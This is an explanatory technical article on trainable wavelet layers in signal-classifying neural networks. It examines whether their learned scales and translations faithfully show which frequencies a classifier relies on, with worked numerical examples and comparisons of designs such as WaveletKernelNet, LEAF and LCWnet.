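# Trainable wavelet layers in neural networks: do the learned scales and translations show which signal features a classifier uses?

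## Wavelets, and what it would mean for a learned parameter to explain a decision

A wavelet is a short oscillation with zero mean. Engineers slide wavelets along a signal to find which frequencies it contains and when, and for decades they chose the wavelets by hand. Some neural networks for sound, machine vibration, brain signals and images now begin with a layer of wavelets whose width, position or shape the network learns along with its other weights. In *Learning filter widths of spectral decompositions with wavelets* (NeurIPS 2018), Khan and Yener presented what they believed was the first network to learn wavelet widths this way. They also wrote that the trained values "reveal the frequency content important to the classification task". If that is right, a person can inspect a trained network's wavelets to see which frequencies, in hertz, its decisions depend on.

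### Classifiers, convolution and gradient descent

A signal classifier takes a recording, stored as a list of evenly spaced measurements (samples), and returns a label such as "cracked bearing" or "shower sound". A neural network computes this label in a series of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output, using adjustable numbers called weights or parameters.

The first layer is often a convolution. A filter, which is a short list of L numbers h, slides along the signal x, and at every position n the layer multiplies the two number by number and adds up the products:

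y(n) = h(0)·x(n) + h(1)·x(n−1) + … + h(L−1)·x(n−L+1)

The output is large where the signal resembles the filter. (Strictly, the signal must resemble the filter's mirror image, but Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet*, note that most software skips the mirroring and that this does not affect the results.) A layer applies many filters to the same signal, and together they form a filter bank.

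Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters from starting values called the initialisation. It measures the network's error E on labelled examples, computes how E would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves that parameter a small step in the direction that reduces E. For a parameter s and a step size γ, the new value is s − γ·∂E/∂s. The parameter can be an entry in a filter or the width of a wavelet, as long as the output varies smoothly with it.

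### Scale, translation and the zero-mean condition

A family of wavelets comes from one fixed shape, the mother wavelet ψ. Stretching it by a scale s and shifting it along the time axis by a translation u gives

ψ(t; s, u) = (1/√s) · ψ((t − u)/s)

where s is positive and the factor 1/√s keeps the energy the same at every scale. The continuous wavelet transform compares a signal x with every member of the family:

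W(s, u) = ∫ x(t) · ψ(t; s, u) dt

(For a complex-valued wavelet, the formula uses the complex conjugate of ψ.) A large value of W means that the signal near time u contains something shaped like the wavelet at that width. A wider wavelet covers more of the signal and smears out the finer details, as the University of Colorado's *Wavelets* page explains. For a fixed s, the transform as a function of u is a convolution of the signal with a single filter. Torrence and Compo's *A Practical Guide to Wavelet Analysis* therefore describes the whole transform as a series of bandpass filters, which let one range of frequencies through and weaken the rest.

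To be a wavelet, a function ψ must satisfy the admissibility condition, which requires the integral of |Ψ(ω)|²/|ω| over all ω to be finite. Here Ψ is the Fourier transform of ψ and gives its response at each frequency ω. Because of the division by |ω|, the integral diverges near ω = 0 unless Ψ(0) = 0. Since Ψ(0) is the integral of ψ, the condition amounts to zero mean for reasonably well-behaved functions, according to the textbook page *Continuous Wavelet Transform*. Zero mean implies that a constant offset in the recording produces no output. Torrence and Compo add that a wavelet must be localised in both time and frequency.

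It is easy to lose the zero mean by accident. The Mexican hat, a common mother wavelet, has the form (1 − t²/s²)·exp(−t²/2s²) up to a constant. Khan and Yener print it without the factor of 2 in the exponent's denominator, and the resulting function does not have zero mean. A short calculation shows that its response to a constant offset is 82 per cent of its peak response, which makes it closer to a smoothing filter than to a wavelet.

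### From scale to hertz: a worked case

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *WaveletKernelNet*, a network for diagnosing faults in machines, use among other shapes the real part of the Morlet wavelet, a cosine under a bell curve:

ψ(t; s, u) = (C/√s) · exp(−(t − u)²/2s²) · cos(5(t − u)/s)

C is a constant. For a recording with 250 samples per second and a wavelet with u = 0 and a scale of 20 samples, the cosine is cos(t/4), with t in samples, and completes a cycle every 2π × 4 ≈ 25.1 samples. That is 9.95 cycles per second, so the centre frequency, the one to which the filter responds most, is about 10 Hz. *A novel spike-and-wave automatic detection in EEG signals* (2019) uses the same Morlet shape and calculates the centre frequency by dividing the mother wavelet's own centre frequency by the product of scale and sampling period. Here that is 0.796/(20 × 0.004), again 9.95 Hz.

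The bell curve determines the bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies the filter lets through. The Fourier transform of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 samples is another bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1/20 radian per sample, or 250/(2π × 20) = 1.99 Hz. The filter's response therefore falls to half its peak at about 7.6 and 12.3 Hz.

The centre frequency and standard deviation both depend on the scale s. Halving s to 10 samples doubles the centre frequency to 19.9 Hz, but it also doubles the standard deviation to 4.0 Hz. This layer therefore cannot produce a narrow filter at 20 Hz, even if the task requires one.

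This simple form of the Morlet satisfies the zero-mean condition only approximately, but its response to a constant offset is less than a hundred-thousandth of its peak response. Lilly and Olhede (2008), in *Higher-Order Properties of Analytic Wavelets*, give the exact version, which subtracts a small correction. *Linear and synchrosqueezed time-frequency representations revisited. Part I* (2013) adds that, with this correction, the Morlet's nominal frequency never exactly equals its peak frequency, though the difference is negligible at the setting used here.

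The frequency a scale corresponds to depends appreciably on the mother wavelet. Torrence and Compo find that the period of the matching oscillation is 1.03 times the scale for their version of the Morlet and about four times the scale for the Mexican hat. A scale of 20 samples at 250 Hz, which corresponded to 10 Hz in the earlier example, corresponds to roughly 3 Hz for a Mexican hat.

The frequency assigned to a scale depends on the conversion rule. Torrence and Compo feed in a pure cosine and find the scale at which the transform has most power. Another rule fixes the scale and finds the frequency that the filter passes most strongly. The difference is negligible for the Morlet wavelet in the worked example, where the two rules give 10.1 and 9.9 Hz, but larger for the Mexican hat, where they give 3.1 and 2.8 Hz. Lilly and Olhede warn that "any assignment of frequency to scale is an interpretation",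 and they define three, based on the peak of the wavelet's frequency response, the mean frequency of that response, and the rate of oscillation at the wavelet's centre. These can differ when the frequency response is asymmetric or the rate of oscillation changes along the wavelet's length.

### Why engineers want a readable first layer

An ordinary convolutional layer learns every entry of every filter. For 80 filters of 100 samples each, Ravanelli and Bengio count 8,000 weights. Their SincNet layer uses bandpass filters and learns only the lower and upper cutoff frequencies of each, or 160 numbers in all. Doubling the filter length doubles the number of weights in the ordinary layer but doesn't change the number SincNet learns. SincNet's filters are not wavelets in the sense used above, but the argument for them is the same. Li and colleagues also learn two numbers per filter, the scale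 and the translation.

Besides saving weights, wavelet layers are appealing because they might be easier to interpret. Ravanelli and Bengio found that free filters trained on speech were often noisy and covered several frequency bands at once, so a person can learn very little from them. Li and colleagues complain that ordinary convolutional networks for diagnosing machine faults give no insight into how they reach a decision, which damages trust in the decision and makes the network harder to improve.

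Chowdhury, Samui and Saha (2026) still make this argument in *SincDPNet*, which presents a small classifier for bathroom sounds, meant for homes where older people live alone and a camera would be unwelcome. They want to explain a mistake in terms of the sound, and they recommend their filters partly because a person can inspect the passbands in hertz. Their reference model has 25 filters of 401 samples each, specified by 50 parameters instead of 10,025.

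In their results, the model with learned cutoffs scored 0.651 on macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. The model with frozen cutoffs scored 0.644, and the model with free filters scored 0.615. The spread between training runs was about 0.05, so none of these gaps is reliable. But if frozen cutoffs do almost as well as learned ones, the particular frequencies learned in training may not have mattered much.

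Unconstrained filters can also be readable. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) describes a network that tells ships apart by their noise, using unconstrained filters of several lengths with random initial values. After training, the clearest filters in the three shorter groups were windowed oscillations of six to eight cycles, much like a wavelet family, with peaks near 354, 121 and 30 Hz for lengths of 127, 511 and 2,047 samples. The network had also learned comb detectors, which respond to a series of evenly spaced frequencies and which no single Morlet wavelet can reproduce. A wavelet layer trained on the same ships would have had easy-to-read parameters but no comb detectors, and the parameters would not have shown that anything was missing.

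### The claim, taken apart

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, separate two things that the word "interpretable" tends to blur. An architecture can have a clear meaning that holds whatever values its parameters take. It is a stronger statement that the particular values in one trained network have a meaning, and ordinary training does not guarantee it. "This network begins with a wavelet transform" is a statement about the architecture. "This network relies on activity near 10 Hz" is a statement about the values, and it needs four things to be true:

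1. The parameter describes the filter.
2. The filter describes what the layer passes on.
3. The later layers use what the layer passes on.
4. That use accounts for the decision.

The parameter describes the filter almost by construction, given the mother wavelet and the sampling rate. Translation is a weaker guide than scale, because a filter that slides along the whole signal is applied at every moment anyway. The description can still fail if the filter is cut too short. Khan and Yener suggest letting the filter length grow to ten times the scale, which leaves plenty of room, but Li and colleagues fixed theirs at 16 samples in their bearing experiments. A Morlet wavelet of scale 20 cut to 16 samples would hold less than two thirds of one cycle. Its mean would not be zero, and its nominal frequency of 10 Hz would describe it poorly.

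The layer's output depends on the signal as well as the filter. *Rational Gaussian wavelets and corresponding model driven neural networks* (2025) rightly notes that a wavelet coefficient at a given scale and translation carries interpretable information about the signal at a given time and frequency. But a filter also passes frequencies near the one it is centred on. The Morlet wavelet in the worked example responds to a 14 Hz oscillation about an eighth as strongly as to a 10 Hz one, so a 14 Hz component eight times as strong as a 10 Hz one produces about the same output. If the 14 Hz component is what separates the classes, the network can use it through a filter that would be labelled "10 Hz".

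SincNet's first layer does not learn how much to amplify each filter's output. Ravanelli and Bengio leave that to the later layers, which turn the filter outputs into a label and which they say can easily give more or less importance to each output. If the next layer multiplies a filter's output by zero, the filter still has a scale, but the scale alone does not show that the output is unused.

Even a filter that the network uses may explain little about its decisions. The smallest version of SincDPNet classified 67.7 per cent of door sounds as "walker or crutch", but only 1.0 per cent of walker and crutch sounds as "door". Both kinds of sound are short knocks spread over many frequencies. Chowdhury and colleagues observe that overlap between average spectra cannot explain such a lopsided error, and they point to timing, since walkers and crutches tend to make repeated impacts. The cause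 could also be a bias in the later layers towards "walker or crutch", and the list of passbands shows neither.

### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what the model's decision depends on, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this can do harm. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

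A wavelet layer's learned parameters are easy to mistake for an explanation of the classifier's decisions. Suppose a network trained on brain recordings ends up with a filter at 10 Hz, and a neurologist recognises the frequency of a familiar rhythm. The match makes it plausible that the classifier uses that rhythm, but the filter would match equally well if the later layers ignored it.

An explanation can also be useful without showing how a system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who work with the system soon do better because they can spot wrong answers by the highlighted punctuation, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Similarly, a wavelet layer can save weights or speed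 up training whether or not its scales explain anything.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone proves it, and that human opinion of how good an explanation looks should play no part in the proof. Two of the tests they collect apply directly to wavelet layers. The first compares models that make the same decisions, and treats differing explanations as evidence against the explanation method. For wavelets, this means training from several initialisations and comparing the final scales. The test is not conclusive, because two networks may reach the same answers by different routes, and each set of scales may then be true of its own network. Scales that differ from run to run are therefore stronger evidence against Khan and Yener's wording, which is about what matters to the task, than against the narrower claim that the scales show what one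 network uses.

The other test is erasure, which involves removing what the explanation ranks as important to see whether the decision changes, or removing what it ranks as unimportant to see whether the decision stays the same. Neither test observes the decision process itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models. It calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

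Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against a yes-or-no verdict on whether an explanation is faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong for some inputs, so they propose asking how faithful it is, for which models and tasks, and for which kinds of input. Learned passbands might explain fairly well how a network tells a shower from a running tap, but hardly explain how it tells a door from a crutch.

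## How trainable wavelet layers are built

Researchers were training wavelets by gradient descent well before Khan and Yener. In 1992 Qinghua Zhang and Albert Benveniste described what they called a wavelet network, in which every unit holds one wavelet with its own scale and translation. The output is a weighted sum:

f(x) = w₁·ψ((x − u₁)/s₁) + … + w_m·ψ((x − u_m)/s_m) + a constant

Here x is a single input value or a short list of them. The aim was to approximate an unknown function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Training adjusted the weights, scales and translations together, shifting and stretching each wavelet until the sum fitted the examples.

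A unit of this kind can also process a whole recording. It multiplies the recording by its wavelet, sample by sample, and sums the products. This inner product equals the wavelet transform W(s, u) at one scale and one translation. The translation is now a position in the recording, so a narrow wavelet with u = 120 responds to a shape like its own around sample 120 but gives almost nothing for the same shape at sample 200. This suits recordings that are already aligned, such as single heartbeats cut from a longer trace, but not recordings of a bearing, where a knock can come at any moment.

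Most current layers therefore use convolution, which applies the wavelet at every position and produces a much larger output. Ten wavelets applied to a heartbeat of 300 samples give 10 numbers as inner products but up to 3,000 as convolutions, which later layers have to condense.

### Learning the scale alone

Khan and Yener's wavelet deconvolution layer is the simplest convolutional design. It takes a recording of N samples and a set of M scales. For each scale, it samples a Mexican hat wavelet at K evenly spaced points centred on zero and slides the resulting filter along the recording. The output has N rows and one column per scale, and goes to an ordinary convolutional network. On a speech task, the layer replaced seven preprocessing settings that engineers would otherwise choose by trial and error.

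Training runs the calculation backwards. The later layers supply ∂E/∂z(j, i), the rate at which the error changes with each number in the output. From these the layer computes how the error changes with each entry k of filter i:

∂E/∂ψᵢ(k) = Σⱼ ∂E/∂z(j, i) · x(j + k)

An ordinary convolutional layer stops here and adjusts every entry separately. The wavelet layer goes one step further and works out how each entry would change if the scale rose slightly:

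∂E/∂sᵢ = Σₖ ∂E/∂ψᵢ(k) · ∂ψᵢ(k)/∂sᵢ

So the K separate corrections combine into one number, and the filter always remains a Mexican hat. Even if a lopsided filter or one with two passbands would reduce the error most, training can apply only the part of that correction that stretches or squeezes the filter.

For Khan and Yener's upside-down version of the Mexican hat, the last factor is a positive constant times s^(−3/2)·(2q² − 7q + 1)·exp(−q/2), where q = t²/s². They print 4q² − 9q + 1 and exp(−q) instead. These terms match the derivative of the wavelet formula they print, but that wavelet does not have zero mean. Anyone who corrects the wavelet by hand therefore has to correct the gradient too.

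A gradient step can push a scale to zero or below, where the wavelet has no meaning, so Khan and Yener require s > 0. Programmers usually enforce such a limit either by clipping, which resets any scale that falls below a chosen floor, or by having the network learn ρ = log s and computing s = exp(ρ), which is positive for every ρ. With the second method, the gradient becomes ∂E/∂ρ = s·∂E/∂s, and equal steps in ρ multiply the frequency by equal factors.

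To be readable, a scale must be large enough as well as positive. At 250 samples per second, the Morlet wavelet from the worked case above has a nominal centre frequency of 199 Hz when its scale is one sample, but a recording at that rate can only represent frequencies up to 125 Hz. The sampled cosine in the filter is then indistinguishable from one at 51 Hz. A sensible floor for this wavelet is about 1.6 samples, the scale at which its nominal frequency reaches 125 Hz.

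Khan and Yener divide the signal's frequency range into as many bins as there are scales. They convert each bin to a range of scales and draw one starting scale at random from each, so the filters cover the whole frequency range before training begins. They suggest a filter length of K = min(10s, N). Such a filter normally extends five times the scale s on either side of its centre, where the properly formed Mexican hat has fallen below a ten-thousandth of its peak. A later section examines their tests of the layer on synthetic signals of known frequency.

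### Adding a translation, and fixing the length

The first layer of WaveletKernelNet, which Li and colleagues call a continuous wavelet convolution layer, learns a translation as well as a scale for each filter. The backward pass has the same structure, with one derivative for each parameter. For the Morlet wavelet, writing τ for (t − u)/s, they are:

∂ψ/∂s = C·s^(−3/2) · exp(−τ²/2) · [(τ² − ½)·cos 5τ + 5τ·sin 5τ]

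∂ψ/∂u = C·s^(−3/2) · exp(−τ²/2) · [τ·cos 5τ + 5·sin 5τ]

In a long filter, translating the wavelet by u samples only delays the output by u samples, but if the filter is short, it can also push the wavelet out of the window. In a 16-sample filter centred on zero, a translation of 8 samples puts the middle of the wavelet at the edge and cuts off half of it.

Li and colleagues used 16-sample filters on bearing recordings sampled at 96,000 samples per second. Each filter lasts a sixth of a millisecond, or one cycle at 6 kHz, so none can hold a complete cycle of a lower frequency. The Morlet wavelet needs more than one cycle. Its central part, two standard deviations either side of the middle, fits only if the scale is at most 4 samples, which puts the centre frequency at 19 kHz or higher. As the centre frequency falls below 19 kHz, truncation makes the nominal frequency less reliable, as it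 did for the 10 Hz filter cut to 16 samples.

An ordinary first layer with 100 filters of 16 samples has 1,700 parameters, since each filter has 16 weights and an added constant called a bias. The wavelet layer has 200. Across the whole network the reduction is only 3 per cent, because the layers Li and colleagues list add up to 46,801 parameters for the ordinary network and 45,301 for theirs. They attribute much faster training to the smaller count, but a 3 per cent cut seems too small to explain that by itself. The fixed waveform, which gives the network usable filters from the start, is at least as likely a cause.

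The next layer is an ordinary convolution that mixes all 100 filter outputs into six channels. Each channel has 500 weights and a bias, so the layer has 3,006 parameters, fifteen times as many as describe the wavelets.

Li and colleagues also leave the choice of mother wavelet to the engineer. They tried the Mexican hat, Morlet and Laplace wavelets. The Laplace wavelet is an oscillation that starts abruptly and dies away, like the ringing of a metal part after it is struck.

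### One gradient step, in numbers

The Morlet filter from the worked case has a scale of 20 samples, a translation of zero and a centre frequency of 9.95 Hz at 250 samples per second. Set C = 1 and give it a pure 12 Hz cosine of height 1, with a peak at the middle of the filter. The output at that position is very nearly

y = 1.253 · √s · exp(−(ωs − 5)²/2)

where ω = 2π × 12/250 = 0.3016 radians per sample. At s = 20 this gives y = 3.291. Its rate of change with scale is

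dy/ds = y · [1/(2s) − ω(ωs − 5)] = 3.291 × (0.0250 − 0.3112) = −0.942

A slightly smaller scale would thus produce a larger output, as it should, because it would move the filter up towards 12 Hz.

Now let the later layers be as simple as possible. They multiply y by a weight of 0.5 and turn the result into a probability that the recording belongs to class A:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.5y)) = 0.838

If the recording belongs to class A, its error by a common measure is E = −ln p = 0.1764. The error's rate of change with y is −0.5 × (1 − p) = −0.0809. Multiplying this by the rate of change of y with s gives ∂E/∂s = (−0.0809) × (−0.942) = 0.0762. With a step size of 1, the new scale is 20 − 0.0762 = 19.924 samples. The centre frequency rises from 9.95 to 9.99 Hz, and the error falls to 0.1707. The gradient for the translation is zero here because the cosine is centred on the filter.

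The filter moves the other way if the same recording belongs to class B. The error is then −ln(1 − p), its rate of change with y is 0.5 × p = 0.419, and the new scale is 20.39, which lowers the centre frequency to 9.75 Hz. Reversing the sign of the later weight would also reverse the direction. In a real network, each change in scale is the sum of such contributions from every position in every recording in the batch. A filter can settle at a frequency because that frequency is characteristic of one class, or because it is far enough from something that would make the two classes harder to tell apart.

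How fast a filter's parameters move depends on the optimiser. Khan and Yener trained their synthetic-signal network with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the gradients so that a parameter seldom moves by more than about the learning rate in one step. They used a learning rate of 0.001. For the filter above to reach 12 Hz, its scale has to fall by 3.42 samples, which at that rate takes more than 3,400 steps even if they are all in the same direction. The distance between the filter's frequency and the signal's also matters. A 25 Hz tone lies so far outside this filter's passband that the output is practically zero, and so is the gradient that would move the filter.

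### Separating frequency from bandwidth

A Morlet layer with one scale per filter cannot make a narrow filter at 20 Hz, as the worked case showed. Gabor filters remove the restriction. They have the same ingredients, an oscillation under a bell curve, but each filter has its own frequency η and its own width σ:

φ(t) = exp(2πiηt) · exp(−t²/2σ²) / (√(2π)·σ)

At 250 samples per second, a filter with η = 0.08 cycles per sample and σ = 20 samples is centred on 20 Hz and has a standard deviation of 2 Hz. In the Morlet layer, a filter could have that standard deviation only if it was centred on 10 Hz.

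*LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) is a trainable front end for sound built around these filters. The layer convolves the recording with each complex filter and takes the squared modulus, which is the sum of the squares of the real and imaginary parts. This measures the energy near η at each moment, wherever the oscillation is in its cycle. A second, bell-shaped filter with a learned width smooths the result, and the layer keeps one value for every 160 samples. The last stage divides each channel by a running average of its recent energy and compresses the range, also with learned settings.

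The version for a large collection of everyday sounds has 64 filters with seven parameters each, for a total of 448 in the front end. Two of the seven set the filter's frequency and width, and the other five control smoothing and compression. The 64 frequencies are therefore only a seventh of the learned parameters, and the last stage can boost a quiet band or reduce a loud one without changing its Gabor filter.

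Zeghidour and colleagues gave up free filters partly to reduce the number of parameters and partly because of problems in early experiments. Free filters learned how much to amplify as well as which frequencies to pass. The compression stage can also amplify, and this overlap could make training unstable. The trained filters were also spiky, and their responses spread widely across the frequency axis.

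To keep training stable, they clip both parameters. The frequency must lie between zero and half the sampling rate, and the width σ must lie between 4.71 samples and 2.35W, where W is the filter length in samples. They chose the limits on σ so that the passband's width, measured between the points of half response, would be between 1/W and 1/2 of the sampling rate. The standard conversion gives passbands narrower than this by a factor of 2π. For 401-sample filters at 16,000 samples per second, it gives nominal passband widths of about 6 Hz to 1,270 Hz.

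The filters cannot reach the 6 Hz figure, because a bell curve with σ = 944 samples is almost flat across a 401-sample window. The window's edges therefore determine the bandwidth, and the real passband is about 48 Hz wide. At the other extreme, the filters lose their zero mean. A filter at 1,000 Hz with the smallest permitted σ responds to a constant offset 18 per cent as strongly as to its centre frequency, and a filter at η = 0 is a smoothing filter. LEAF's filters are therefore wavelets over much of the permitted range but not all of it.

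Zeghidour and colleagues list the fixed filter length among the hand-made choices they had not yet removed. In *EfficientLEAF*, Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022) let filter lengths and output spacing differ between filters and replaced the last stage with operations that run better in parallel. They matched LEAF's accuracy with 3 per cent of the computation. *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?* (2024) compares trained Gabor filters with their starting values and suggests that learning them may not help, a result discussed in a later section.

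*GREEN* (Paillard, Hipp and Engemann, 2025) uses the same two parameters per wavelet for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Its standard network has 10 wavelets and therefore 20 wavelet parameters. The widths normally start out following the Morlet rule, under which width shrinks as frequency rises, but training can move them away from it. Any departure from the rule is directly visible in the parameters.

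All the wavelets in GREEN have the same length in samples, whatever their frequency, because the next stage needs filtered signals with equal numbers of samples. That stage computes covariances, which measure how strongly two signals vary together, across different frequencies as well as different electrodes. The diagonal of the resulting table holds the power at each electrode and frequency, a quantity that neuroscientists already use. The later layers receive only these summaries, which don't preserve the timing within each ten-second window.

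### Letting the shape change

In all the layers so far an engineer picks the mother wavelet. Two designs from 2025 learn it, in very different ways.

*Rational Gaussian wavelets and corresponding model driven neural networks* starts from a bell curve and multiplies it by a ratio of polynomials:

ψ(t) = C · P(t) · v(t) · exp(−t²/2)

The polynomial P is t multiplied by factors of the form (t − a)(t + a), so it crosses zero at t = 0 and at pairs of points on either side. Training moves these pairs. The function v is one divided by a polynomial that is never zero for real t, but the wavelet has a sharp peak wherever that polynomial comes close to zero. Training also moves these peaks by moving the poles, the complex values of t where the polynomial is zero. Because P is odd and the wavelet's other factors are even, the left half of the wavelet is the negative of the right half, so its mean is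 zero for any parameter values. To keep the poles off the real line, the paper suggests replacing the relevant parameter b with b² plus a small constant, which is similar to the exponential trick for scales.

The network applies this wavelet to single heartbeats of 300 samples, without convolution. It has 10 wavelets, each with its own scale and translation, and all 10 share one mother shape with 3 adjustable zeros and 4 poles. Each pole takes two numbers, so there are 31 parameters in total (20 for the scales and translations, 3 for the zeros and 8 for the poles). The 10 output coefficients go to a single hidden layer of 15 units.

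The layer finds the weighted sum of its 10 wavelets that comes closest to the heartbeat, and passes on the weights as those coefficients. They are not quite inner products, and the difference matters when wavelets overlap. Suppose two wavelets, each of unit energy, have an inner product of 0.5 with each other, and the signal is identical to the first. Inner products would give coefficients of 1 and 0.5, but the fit gives 1 and 0 because the first wavelet already accounts for the whole signal. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other wavelets are in the set. The paper concludes from an error bound that its coefficients approach the true wavelet transform as sampling becomes finer, but in this example the transform gives 0.5 for the second wavelet and the fit gives 0, however fine the sampling.

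Learning the wavelet's shape improved detection of ventricular ectopic beats, which are extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. With 10 coefficients each, the network with a learned shape detected 85.5 per cent of these beats and the one with a fixed Mexican hat wavelet detected 51.7 per cent. A comparison layer built from Hermite functions, another family of oscillating curves, detected 82.8 per cent, so fitting the shape of a heartbeat well may matter more than using wavelets.

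The paper also reports where the trained wavelets ended up. One lay over the P wave, the small bump before the main spike. Ectopic beats lack this wave, and the wavelet's coefficient was fairly large in an example of a normal beat and small in an ectopic one. This agrees with what cardiologists look for, and because each wavelet has a definite place in the beat, its translation is much easier to interpret than in a convolutional layer. But the training error includes a penalty for reproducing the heartbeat badly. Most beats in the data are normal and have a P wave, so the penalty alone would reward putting a wavelet there, even if it didn't help the classifier. Training without the penalty, or removing that one coefficient from the trained network, would help show whether the wavelet serves classification or only reconstruction.

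Yamamoto and Maya (2025), in *Learnable Continuous Wavelet Transform Network*, give the shape far more freedom. Their LCWnet draws the mother wavelet's frequency response with two small neural networks, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part. Each takes a frequency k and returns a height, which the design multiplies by two ramps:

height(k) = network(k) · max(k, 0) · max(k_max − k, 0)

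The ramps make the response zero at k = 0, at the chosen maximum, k_max, and everywhere outside that range, which guarantees the admissibility condition for any weights. The layer then convolves the recording with the wavelet at 64 fixed scales. For each scale, it multiplies the recording's Fourier transform by a stretched copy of the response curve and transforms back. The layer needs no chosen filter length, but a wavelet confined to a band of frequencies cannot also be short in time, so in principle each one extends over the whole recording.

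Each of the two networks has three hidden layers of 128 units, so the mother wavelet depends on about 67,000 weights. Nobody can interpret these weights one by one, so a person has to plot the wavelet instead. Even then, a single scale can correspond to two frequency bands. On two sets of clean speech, where the task was to tell men from women, the real part of the wavelet had a small peak near zero frequency and a larger one at a higher frequency. The scale also loses its fixed meaning during training because, as Yamamoto and Maya point out, the response to a given signal shifts from one scale to another as the wavelet's shape changes. The limit on k_max is partly meant to contain this shift.

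The extra freedom added little accuracy. LCWnet beat the best of three standard wavelets on all seven speech and machine-sound datasets, but only by 0.08 to 0.66 percentage points. Each wavelet has only one score per dataset, so gains this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

### Learned filters in the discrete transform

The discrete wavelet transform uses two short filters instead of a formula for the wavelet. A low-pass filter keeps the signal's slow variation, and a high-pass filter keeps the detail. The transform discards every second output of each filter, then repeats the procedure on the slow part. Each level halves the frequency range of the slow part, so after five levels it covers the lowest thirty-second of the original range.

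A network can learn the entries of these filters directly. Four filters of six entries each, for example, define the transform with 24 numbers. Most choices of entries do not give a wavelet transform, so *Neural Network Compression via Learnable Wavelet Transforms* (Wolter, Lin and Yao, 2020) adds two penalties to the training error. One grows when the inverse transform fails to recover the signal, and the other grows when discarding samples leaves false frequencies behind. These penalties discourage violations but do not prevent them, so the trained filters meet the two conditions only approximately, whereas the rational Gaussian wavelet and LCWnet satisfy theirs by construction.

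Wolter and colleagues used trainable wavelets to make networks smaller rather than to interpret them. They replaced large weight matrices in the later layers with a wavelet transform. On handwritten digits, this cut a network from 431,000 parameters to 36,000, with an error rate of 0.74 per cent compared with 0.87 per cent for the original. The learned wavelets act on the output of earlier layers, not on the input image, so they don't correspond to particular frequencies in the image.

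The lifting scheme is another route to the same kind of transform. It splits a signal into its even-numbered samples xₑ and odd-numbered samples xₒ, and computes a slow part c and a detail part d:

c = xₑ + U(xₒ)

d = xₒ − P(c)

U is the update step and P is the prediction step. Suppose the samples are xₑ = 6 and xₒ = 4, with U(xₒ) = xₒ and P(c) = c/2. Then c = 6 + 4 = 10 and d = 4 − 10/2 = −1. Reversing the steps recovers the samples: xₒ = −1 + 5 = 4 and xₑ = 10 − 4 = 6. This reversal works for any functions U and P, which makes lifting attractive for learning.

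Bastidas Rodriguez, Gruson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Adaptive Wavelet Network*, use small convolutional networks for U and P and apply them to images, first along the rows and then along the columns. The image size determines the number of levels, five for an image 224 pixels wide. Reversibility does not make c a slow part or d a detail, so two penalties push them that way: one favours small values of d, and the other keeps the mean of c close to the mean of the input. (It would discourage the example above, where the mean doubles from 5 to 10.)

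Bastidas Rodriguez and colleagues call the network interpretable because each level produces a recognisable coarse picture and its details. But the network has no scales or translations to read, and its update and predict operators, U and P, are nonlinear, so no single frequency response describes them. Two ordinary convolutional layers come before the first lifting step, so the transform analyses learned features of the image rather than raw pixels.

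Learned discrete transforms remain in use. In *Effective Series Decomposition and Components Learning for Time Series Generation*, Ma and Huang (2025) train a low-pass filter inside a model that generates artificial time series, using a standard Daubechies wavelet in the set-up. A conventional transform splits the frequency range in the middle at every level, but the learned filter can split it elsewhere.

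### The scattering transform

A scattering transform is a short cascade of wavelet filters, traditionally with nothing learned. It convolves the signal with a wavelet, takes the modulus, which leaves the strength of the oscillation and drops its phase, and averages the result with a smoothing filter φ:

S₁ = |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ

Averaging makes the output stable when the signal shifts a little, but it also wipes out changes in strength. A 40 Hz hum that swells and fades twice a second looks almost steady after averaging over several seconds. The second-order coefficients recover what was lost by applying another wavelet before the averaging:

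S₂ = ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ

With ψ₁ near 40 Hz and ψ₂ near 2 Hz, S₂ measures the swelling. The transform also keeps the signal's plain average, S₀ = x ∗ φ.

*Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) uses trainable wavelets to process images. Each filter is a two-dimensional Morlet wavelet with four learned parameters: the width of its bell curve, its frequency, its orientation and its aspect ratio, which sets how elongated it is. A correction term keeps each filter's mean at zero for any values of these parameters. Two scales and eight orientations, for example, give 16 filters and 64 parameters. In a smaller variant, the filters at each scale share one set of four parameters and differ only by fixed rotations, which reduces the total to 8. Training can start from the traditional evenly spaced filters or from random ones, which the later section on starting values compares.

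The first and second orders use the same filters. A filter's learned frequency describes a pattern in the image when the filter is applied first, and how quickly another pattern's strength varies when the filter is applied second. The frequency alone therefore does not show which of these the classifier depends on.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What it learns | What it fixes in advance | How it applies the wavelet |
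|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Benveniste's wavelet network | Weight, scale and translation of each unit | Mother wavelet, number of units | One value per unit, at the input point; one inner product when the input is a recording |
| Wavelet deconvolution, Khan and Yener | Scale | Mexican hat shape; the filter length can follow the scale | Convolution |
| WaveletKernelNet, Li and colleagues | Scale and translation | Mother wavelet, filter length (16 samples for bearings) | Convolution |
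| LEAF, Zeghidour and colleagues | Frequency and width, plus smoothing and compression | Bell-curve envelope, filter length (401 samples) | Convolution |
| GREEN, Paillard and colleagues | Frequency and width | Bell-curve envelope, one length for all wavelets | Convolution |
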